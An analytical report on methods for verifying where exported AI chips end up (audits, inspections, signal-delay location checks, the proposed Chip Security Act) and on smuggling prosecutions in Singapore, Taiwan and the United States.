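A reviewer takes a random sample of exported chips and collects the papers for each one, including the licence, export filing, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement. The reviewer first checks that the parties, quantities and destinations match what officials authorised, then compares the carrier's tracking data and the air waybill or bill of lading with the receiving warehouse's records. These checks establish a chain of custody for each chip or show where it breaks.

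BIS already has the power to review such documents, although Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically it does so. Following chips through several owners is harder. Nvidia may sell to a server maker such as Dell, which sells to a distributor, which sells to one of many small resellers. US law still applies to the later sales, but an investigator would need to see foreign companies' books, usually with help from their governments. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend the method mainly for direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

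The documents may also be false. Comparing documents from several companies makes forgery harder, because the forger has to make them all agree, but it does not help if the companies are colluding.

### Visiting the data centre

Before a site inspection, the data centre's operator sends the inspectors its licence, a list of the chips' serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany them. On site, the inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers of a random sample and compare both with the records. They take photographs with the time and location attached, and write a report that lists any discrepancies.

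Inspectors also need to confirm that the machines work, that nobody has tampered with the labels and that the staff are who they claim to be. US prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro staged an inspection with non-working replicas. Serial numbers are therefore best used as a quick first check. Attestation is a stronger test, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

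The inspectors also need to know which chips should be in a building today. BIS's records show what exporters have shipped, which may differ from what should be there now, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres with the special authorisation had to keep such logs and report twice a year. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, applicants for a national version of that authorisation also had to show they could verify that the chips had not left the intended country. The authorisation no longer exists, but BIS could put similar duties into individual licences.

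An inspection can still be useful without an exact list, for example if the building is clearly too small for the number of chips its owner has bought.

### Inspecting by video

Inspecting by video saves the cost of travel. In one version, fixed cameras film the racks and send encrypted pictures to the inspectors. International inspectors have used similar cameras to monitor nuclear material. Each camera has a digital certificate that identifies it, and at least one other camera films it to record any tampering.

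The other version is a live tour. A staff member carries a camera through the building while the auditor chooses where to go, which rack to open and which serial number to show. The auditor may also ask the staff member to hold up a new code, which an earlier recording could not include.

The main weakness of video checks is that AI can generate convincing fake video, possibly in real time. Unpredictable requests and sensors that detect movement without images make faking harder. Avellar and Grunewald rate both versions as medium, but the CSET researchers conclude that video is not secure enough to qualify. Video seems most useful as a follow-up at a site inspectors have already visited, because they know what the rooms should look like.

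Either version requires the data centre's consent. It may object to cameras that could film other customers' equipment, although limiting the tour to the relevant racks would reduce that problem. US officials might also need the host state's permission, since they would be inspecting a building on its territory, even if only by live video.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips on a register instead of every one. If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 300 works about as well for a register of a million chips as for one of 10,000.

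The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of chips that are missing. If 10% are missing, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, 300 checks give a 26% chance, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

These figures assume that the register is complete and that each check correctly shows whether a chip is present. Inspectors who draw numbers from the register will never select a chip that is absent from it, however many they draw. If false labels or replicas fool inspectors half the time when they look for a missing chip, the chance of detection with 300 checks and 1% of chips missing falls from 95% to 78%.

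The calculation also assumes that inspectors draw chips from the whole register. If one of 100 equally sized data centres has secretly sent all its chips to China, 1% of the chips are again missing. Inspectors who pick five data centres at random and check 60 chips in each make 300 checks, but they have only a 5% chance of visiting the empty one. Random site visits are therefore a poor way to find a single large diversion. Visits work better when other evidence has already identified a suspicious site.

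### Calling chips back at short notice

BIS or an auditor could sample chips from many sites by asking their owners to send them in. It would draw serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip's identity and return it. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or did not arrive, BIS would investigate.

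The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. Data centres replace faulty chips anyway, so removing a few more should not disrupt them much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare during the check.

Somebody also has to maintain the register. At that replacement rate, about 0.9% of the entries will be out of date after two years if nobody records the chips that data centres retire. An inspector looking for the missing 1% in the earlier example would then get almost as many false alarms as real discoveries.

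BIS has no central register to draw the numbers from, and one that covered resales abroad would need help from foreign companies and governments. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. The paper suggests starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

The paper gives mail-in inspections a high rating, but the CSET researchers think they are not secure enough. Their caution seems justified, because a parcel shows only that the owner could deliver the chip in time, while an inspector at a data centre sees the chip in place. BIS could make these inspections a licence condition, which would secure the owner's consent. But the host state might still object to US diplomats collecting evidence against local companies.

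### Timing a signal

The method that has attracted the most attention in Washington uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip. The chip uses attestation to prove its identity in the reply, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server.

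Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur in a straight line, and the southern tip of Hainan island is about 1,900 km away. A signal from Kuala Lumpur would need at least 25 milliseconds to travel to Shenzhen and back, or 19 milliseconds for Hainan. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a genuine reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in either place.

The same reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within 1,000 km. More servers would narrow the area. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), acknowledges that the method is much less precise than GPS. However, a false location is harder to produce with this method than with GPS.

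A long delay proves much less than a short one. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from 4,000 km away, or from the next street over a slow connection. Ordinary network faults will therefore cause some false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, argues that checks deter violators less if they can dismiss suspicious results as malfunctions, but that an agreement will not survive if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation. The essay recommends testing for false alarms beforehand and agreeing on how to investigate them.

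Skilled offenders may also be able to manipulate the delays, take over a trusted server or extract a chip's secret key. More servers in high-risk regions would make the delays harder to manipulate. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose addressing stolen keys by identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

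The system would be cheap compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about costs and offenders, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal delay still has "serious limitations". He recommends supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

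Chips cannot respond to signals while they are boxed, so signal checks miss diversion during shipping and storage. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. These devices help investigators follow a suspect shipment, but they are not a routine check on every buyer. Signal checks also do not work for a data centre that keeps its chips off the internet, so inspectors would have to visit it.

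The chipmaker has to build the system, and the operator has to let the chips reply. The host state does not have to send officers or open any files, though it could forbid the software on its territory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls adding location features to chip firmware a "tame" technical problem and enforcing export controls a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clean solution. BIS may learn from a missing reply which data centre to investigate, but someone still has to gain access to the building.

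### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia first planned an optional location feature but now requires some customers to use one. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an unreleased update that estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately and planned to let customers decide whether to install it.

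Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The software works with three generations of chips, including the H100's, but supports attestation only on the newer two.

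On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue its own checks at customers' sites. A manager at a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips.

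Nvidia has not set a deadline for the requirement or explained how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has announced no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The figure of 100,000 chips is weak evidence of success against smuggling, because the software was optional until now and smugglers had no reason to install it. A universal requirement would be more informative, since BIS could compare the chips that report their location with the chips Nvidia has sold.

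Nvidia runs the service that receives the location data, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the chips. BIS could test the system by inspecting a sample of sites, but the Malaysian government would have to rely on Nvidia or BIS unless it received the data as well.

### Checking customers and their stated purposes

Exporters already collect basic information about their customers. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald want them to identify the customer's real owners, parent companies, directors and data-centre addresses, and to check these against US government blacklists. Commercial databases can automate much of the work. The exporter would then certify that it had resolved every warning sign. These checks can stop a sale before a chip leaves the factory, but they cannot show where the chip goes afterwards. Both the databases and Taiwan's list of entities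 of concern may also miss a new shell company.

To audit an exporter's customer checks, an auditor reads the customer files and looks for skipped steps or signs that sales staff avoided asking awkward questions. BIS could then use computers to compare the reports with licences and shipping records and find customers without a report. A good result shows that the exporter followed the procedure, but the customer could still have lied.

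A third check is to compare the customer's declared use with its actual business. If a small biology laboratory orders enough chips to train a large language model, the auditor should ask why. Company registers and annual reports provide much of the evidence, and an auditor who knows the country can judge whether they are reliable. A front company with a plausible business will pass, so the paper rates the method as low.

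Exporters can make all three checks a condition of sale. But customers in some countries may need permission under privacy or secrecy laws to hand over details of their owners and clients.

### Auditing rented computing power

Location checks cannot show who uses a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running ordinary services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

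The evidence is in the data centre's allocation logs and billing records. Under the method in Avellar and Grunewald, the provider calculates the total number of operations each customer performed over the period by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved. An auditor compares this total with the customer's bills and, if possible, with electricity consumption.

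That total does not show whether a data centre is over the new US limit, which is based on available computing power rather than work done. One Chinese customer might use 800 H100s for a week, while another uses 100 for eight weeks. At the same rate of use, both perform the same number of operations, but only the first has access to more than 12 million TPP. To enforce the rule, auditors need to know how many chips a customer could use at once, as well as the total on the bill.

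Some customers may also divide their work between several providers. The paper suggests that providers share information about these customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Even full sharing would not identify the company behind a shell customer, so an audit of computing power also depends on good checks of who the customers are.

The data centre must open its most sensitive commercial records, and may need its customers' consent. BIS can make access a condition of a licence.

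### Auditors with official approval

BIS has too few inspectors to carry out these checks on a large scale. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, an idea that Grunewald and Onni Aarne developed in a separate report in March 2026. Accredited auditors could visit data centres, direct video tours, review customer files and send standard reports to BIS. No such accreditation system exists yet.

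Private auditors would avoid some sovereignty problems. A Malaysian data centre can agree by contract to let an auditing firm inspect its racks, whereas US government officers need the Malaysian government's permission. But if the firm sends all its findings to Washington, Malaysia may still see it as a foreign enforcement agency.

If a data centre chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to overlook problems, because it wants repeat business. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors at random, rechecking some of their work and withdrawing accreditation from careless firms.

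### The Chip Security Act

A US bill would make some of these proposals law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill and that the Trump administration had not endorsed the act.

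Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the measure in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the measure had a good chance of becoming law.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism must make it possible, as far as practicable, to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections.

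The law's effect would depend on which mechanism the department chose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies and signal checks. Regular signal checks with follow-up visits would give BIS much better evidence than it has now, but a company's statement that its chips are in place is not independent verification.

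Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or come at short notice. A data centre that knows the date could prepare for the visit. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring unannounced visits. The quoted text may leave a larger gap for chips already abroad. It applies when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover chips whose owner and use stay the same.

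### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are impossible, but nobody has publicly shown that they work at scale against a determined smuggler.

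Security is a more serious concern. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this and has campaigned with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Security specialists cited by TRT World also say that engineers can add location checks without compromising the chip or its user's confidential data. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill's text must not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions.

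That clause limits what the US government can demand under the act, but it doesn't prove to a Chinese buyer that the software on a particular chip is harmless. Open-source code helps because customers can inspect the program on their servers, but they can't inspect Nvidia's cloud service in the same way. The chipmaker could let outside experts examine the firmware, and it could limit the data that leaves the building to a signed reply and the reply's response time. A government that suspects the chipmaker of working with US intelligence might still refuse.

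Critics also fear that tracking will drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He warns that the same could happen with AI chips. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

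The satellite case shows that export rules can create competitors. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence about tracking, because the United States already limits which chips Chinese customers can buy. They do not show how a customer in Malaysia would respond to a location check on a chip it can legally buy. CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS could approve more exports if it could verify where the chips were, which would help American companies compete. That benefit depends on BIS loosening its licensing, which the provisions quoted above do not require.

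## What the smuggling investigations show

Investigations in Singapore, Taiwan and the United States show how some checks on AI chips worked in practice. They concern particular shipments, so unlike official statistics, they show which permission the exporter needed, who checked the buyer, what the check missed and how officials found out.

Most of the claims below are allegations. In the four main cases, only one defendant is known to have pleaded guilty, and no trial verdict has been reported. The American server maker Super Micro appears as a supplier in all four, though no government has charged the company itself.

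### Singapore: servers declared for Malaysia

Singapore's fraud case began with an anonymous tip-off. Police raided premises on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men the next day. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025), Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Officials suspected that someone had lied about the servers' final destination. Shanmugam could not say how many servers there were or whether they had left Malaysia, and said only that they "may contain Nvidia chips".

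At the time, BIS required no destination licence for advanced chips going to Singapore or Malaysia, the declared destinations, while shipments to China needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse. Whether any official reviewed a sale in advance therefore depended on where the buyer said the chips were going.

The main check on that statement was the suppliers' screening. Police allege that the buyers misled Dell, Super Micro and Asus, which delivered the servers. Singapore's customs officers also had declarations, but they could not follow the goods abroad. "We have no visibility beyond our borders", the minister said. He had asked the United States for the suppliers' records and Malaysia for information on where the servers went, and said the final charges would depend on the answers.

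On 1 July 2026, 16 months after the first charges, prosecutors charged four companies, and the authorities had seized S$56 million in assets (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Five days later, prosecutors charged one of the original defendants with nine further counts of fraud and money laundering. They accuse him of spending more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house (Alkhatib 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

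In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, a company director, with 41 counts of consenting to money laundering by two companies he helped run, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The companies had bought 917 servers worth more than US$100 million between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which relays CNA's reporting. The case now covers five people and six companies, and the newest defendants return to court on 4 January 2027.

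The authorities do not claim that every server held Nvidia chips. The average price, about US$110,000, seems low for a machine with eight H100s, so some of the servers may have held weaker chips or none. The number of servers is therefore a poor measure of the controlled computing power involved.

Money-laundering charges let Singapore pursue later buyers of the servers as well as the people who dealt with the suppliers. Prosecutors have to prove that someone obtained a server by a false statement, but not that it reached China. The best evidence of the false statement may be in a Malaysian warehouse or an American sales file.

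### Megaspeed: one company and two investigations

Singapore's police and customs service also began investigating the cloud-computing company Megaspeed in February 2025. Megaspeed, which is incorporated in Singapore, began as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business and grew very quickly. According to Bloomberg figures quoted in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, its group imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, making it the largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

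The US Commerce Department had started its own inquiry in 2024, after monitoring for possible diversion detected suspicious activity. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the timeline that the Commerce and Justice Departments published on 16 November 2026. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents carried out an end-use check and interviewed the chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

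The two governments describe the June check differently. *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (The Business Times, 2026) reports the American account, in which officials from both countries conducted it. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) says that BIS conducted the check, that Megaspeed took part voluntarily, and that Singapore's police interviewed the chief executive the same day for their own case. The ministry adds that this was how Singapore first learned of American interest in the company. If so, the two countries had been investigating Megaspeed for four months without exchanging information.

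The ministry said the servers under investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". This limited what the check could establish, because officers visiting a company in Singapore could read its papers and question its managers but couldn't count machines in Johor. Neither government has published the check's findings.

Whether the Megaspeed deals needed a licence depends on facts that are still unknown. If Megaspeed installed the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, it could have pointed to BIS's old advice that renting out computing power is not an export. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, a supplier would have needed a licence from the start, and anyone who sent the servers on to China would have needed one in any case. Large purchases and Chinese customers are therefore not enough to prove an offence.

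The most striking evidence comes from a search in Indonesia, but it rests on one anonymous official's account. In early 2026, police searched Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found unused server racks but no AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official said investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China. Shipping records show the subsidiary importing H100s and other Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026).

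Together, the empty racks and the import records raise the question of where the hardware is, but Megaspeed uses more than one site in Indonesia, so the chips may have been at another. The shipping dates also suggest a limit to Nvidia's sales ban. Nvidia had refused to supply Megaspeed since June 2025, but server makers delivered the hardware, so if any controlled chips arrived in 2026, Megaspeed was still getting them from another supplier.

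Singapore blames the slow progress of its case partly on the United States. On 7 July 2025 its police and prosecutors told American officials that Super Micro was giving them limited cooperation, and asked for help. They repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September, and say they received little help. In February 2026 they concluded they could not show that the former chief executive had committed an offence over the server declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role and returned her passport, and she left the country that day.

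This account comes only from Singapore's government, which has reason to defend its decision to let a suspect leave. The Justice Department added nothing when The Straits Times asked about it for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. But American prosecutors may have had a good reason for silence, because sharing the Super Micro records Singapore wanted might have warned the suspects in their own case. They announced charges against a co-founder of Super Micro three weeks after the former chief executive left Singapore.

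On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, its public blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export law, and BIS will probably refuse to grant one. The seven firms include subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand and a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The list published by The Straits Times does not include the Indonesian subsidiary.

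To list Megaspeed, BIS only had to determine that the company was acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, so the listing is not a finding of guilt. It came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company and 13 months after Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). It also came days after a personal scandal at Nvidia put Megaspeed on the front pages, so publicity may explain the timing as well as evidence does. During those 17 months, a supplier who checked only the public blacklist would have found nothing against Megaspeed.

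By early December neither country had charged Megaspeed. Singapore is still investigating it and six people, none of whom has been in the country since the case began. The company says it has hired a US law firm to inventory its chips. The inventory would answer the central question only if it gave serial numbers and locations and Megaspeed let officials check it against the actual machines.

### Keelung: an inspection before the sale

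The Taiwanese case concerns 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors in Keelung say that 74 reached China in early 2026 and that the authorities stopped the other 56 on their way to Japan. According to the Associated Press (2026), 50 of the 74 passed through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. At eight chips a server, the 74 servers held 592 chips with a combined TPP of about 32 million, well over twice the amount that now triggers the US control on data centres.

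The buyer, a Taiwanese company called Flying Tiger, said it would keep the servers in a local data centre, which would not have required an export permit. The main safeguard was a company rule that Nvidia and Super Micro staff must visit the buyer before any large sale, and they visited in September 2025. *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, describes prosecutors' allegations that an Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee went on the visit and hid from their colleagues that Flying Tiger had not rented enough space. The manager then allegedly told Nvidia that the inspection was complete.

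Avellar and Grunewald rate site inspection as highly reliable, but the offenders they consider do not include dishonest employees of the seller. The visit also took place before delivery, so it could have shown at most that the buyer had room for the servers. A second visit in early 2026, by people who earned nothing from the sale, would have been much more likely to discover that the machines were gone.

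The case was discovered at the border, when customs officers demanded a permit for the 56 servers bound for Japan. It is not clear why they noticed that shipment but not the 16 servers that went straight to China. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its employees. Taiwan's permit requirement stopped part of the order, but the company may have helped officials apply it.

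Officials in Taiwan could see that servers left for Indonesia but not whether they stayed there. Customs records in Indonesia and Japan might have shown the onward journeys, but there is no sign that Taiwan received any of those records before the servers were gone.

The main charges are forgery and breach of trust, and prosecutors want five-year sentences for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager. The Associated Press and Bloomberg report nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. Bloomberg calls the case Taiwan's first known crackdown on this trade.

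### The Super Micro indictment: replicas at an inspection

On 19 March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who was then a director and senior executive; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. They are charged with conspiracy to break export-control law, smuggling, and defrauding the government. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

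According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered about US$2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 and passed them on to customers in China. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* reports that about US$510 million worth of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That rush ended around 15 May, when companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. The prosecutors' account does not establish a connection, but a buyer who expected new licence requirements would have had a reason to hurry.

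Sales to China needed a US licence, while sales to the Southeast Asian company appeared lawful as long as it was the real user. Super Micro's compliance staff went to check, and prosecutors say they saw thousands of non-working replicas while the real servers were in China. The staff apparently had to judge the servers by appearance, but they could have exposed a replica by asking for it to be switched on.

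The buyer's importance to Super Micro may have affected how carefully the company checked it. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company supplied one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. A customer that large deserves more checks, but its size also gives a sales team more reason to want them finished quickly. Prosecutors also allege that a senior executive was helping the buyer.

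*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October in a deal with prosecutors. A court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea is good evidence that diversion took place, but it does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

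The Justice Department credits an FBI investigation but has not explained what started it. Governments in the region learned little from it beforehand. In April a member of Singapore's parliament asked whether the United States had told the government of any involvement by people or companies there. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs answered in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) that the United States had not approached Singapore to share such information.

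### Other American cases

The Super Micro indictment is the largest of several. In December 2025, Reuters reported that two men were in custody over an alleged scheme to send H100 and H200 chips to China from U.S. warehouses. Another man and his company had already pleaded guilty in October. The announcement of the case coincided with President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, so the government was prosecuting people over exports of a chip it was about to license.

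The Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling. UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that the charges were brought during the Trump administration. Public announcements appear to account for most of the defendants: three people in the Super Micro case, three in the case from December, three accused of trying to send chips through Thailand, four in Florida, and one man in California who allegedly sent US$300 million of servers to China.

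The two departments also said that penalties in export-control cases had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. That figure covers all exports, not only chips, and one or two large settlements can change it greatly. The departments made the statement while critics were asking why the Commerce Department had taken so long to blacklist Megaspeed, so the departments had a reason to choose flattering numbers.

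### How the cases came to light

An anonymous informant prompted the Singapore fraud investigation, American trade monitoring identified Megaspeed, and customs in Taiwan stopped the last shipment there by demanding a permit. None of the cases is known to have started with a random inspection or a routine end-use check. Company staff are known to have visited the buyer before the scheme was exposed in two cases, and both times the visit reassured the seller.

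Criminal cases mostly involve checks that someone got past, because a site visit that works may lead the seller to refuse the order, leaving no smuggling to prosecute. Site visits could therefore stop most smugglers even though both visits in these cases failed. The two failures do show that sellers should not treat a completed visit as proof.

In both the Keelung case and the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors accuse the seller's employees of helping the buyer. A better inspection method would not fix this problem. Sellers profit from the sale and employ the people who know best what an inspection looks for, which is a reason to let BIS or the host government choose the inspectors and to have someone outside the sales department read their report.

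The prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan also show that some places outside the supplier arrangements will act, which is often doubted. Both have arrested people, seized goods or assets, and brought serious charges over chips that American rules restrict. They did so without adopting those rules and, in Singapore's case, without an American request. There is less evidence that Malaysia will act. Its only published position on Megaspeed seems to be a December 2025 statement, reported by the minor outlet Crypto News Navigator, that the trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations and would welcome more information.

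But these prosecutions depend on a lie to a supplier, an employer or an official. They therefore show that local police can act against people who lie in the chip trade, which is narrower than enforcing the export controls.

### Why the evidence stays in separate countries

No single government could trace a server's whole route. The United States had the suppliers' records and authority over American companies. Singapore had the contracts and customs declarations, and it held a suspect's passport for eight months. The buildings where the servers were supposed to be were in Malaysia and Indonesia. An investigator needs all three kinds of evidence to show that a particular server went somewhere other than its declared destination.

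The countries were also trying to prove different offences, a knowing export without a licence in the United States and a false statement in Singapore. A sales email in California could help prove both, but prosecutors rarely share evidence from a live case, and they will be even more careful if the other government might question the suspects' colleagues.

Company cooperation doesn't solve the problem either. Super Micro says it is helping the investigations in the United States and Taiwan, but Singapore says the company gave limited help there. Super Micro may have had legal reasons, such as advice to say nothing abroad during an American investigation of its executives. Whatever the reason, foreign police have little power to obtain records in California unless American authorities choose to use their own powers to help.

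Prime Minister Wong told The Straits Times and other media in November 2026 that Singapore and the United States were still trying to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips and verify its purchase documents. That was 21 months after Singapore opened its case, which left plenty of time for anyone who wanted to move or resell a server.

### Better enforcement or more smuggling?

American officials present a rise in prosecutions as a success of enforcement, but Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, treats the Super Micro case as a sign that the barrier around China is porous. The same number of cases can fit either reading, because it equals the number of schemes multiplied by the share that investigators catch, and both are unknown. The figures in the table are invented.

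| Schemes in a period | Share caught | Cases | Schemes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 30 | 20% | 6 | 24 |
| 60 | 10% | 6 | 54 |

Suppose the first row describes one year and one of the other rows describes the next. Cases triple to six whichever row that is, so a newspaper reader could not tell from the number of cases which row applies. In the second row, enforcement has improved greatly. In the last row, the share of schemes caught has halved and nearly seven times as many go undetected.

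The share of a known shipment that officials stopped is not a detection rate, which must also account for schemes they did not discover. Customs stopped 56 of the 130 servers in the Keelung case, or 43%, but that figure covers only one discovered scheme.

Investigators may be getting faster, but recent cases are weak evidence of it. The Keelung servers left Taiwan in early 2026 and the first arrests were public by May, whereas the sales in the Super Micro indictment allegedly ran through 2024 and 2025 before anyone was charged. However, a report from December 2026 can include a scheme that began that year only if somebody discovered it within a year. Recent cases will always look quick because the slower discoveries are still to come.

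The charges are also a poor test of recent policy because they lag behind the sales. Most of those brought in 2026 concern servers sold in 2024 and 2025, before the November rule and largely before Malaysia's permit directive. Even if those measures work, the number of new cases could rise for another year or two while prosecutors work through old shipments.

The cases support firmer conclusions about scale. Sun's guilty plea makes it hard to deny that large diversion happens, though Nvidia's chief executive once suggested otherwise when he said he had seen no evidence of chip smuggling. If prosecutors prove their figures, one network sent half a billion dollars of servers to China in about three weeks while the supplier's checks were in force, which would set a high minimum for how much got through in 2025.

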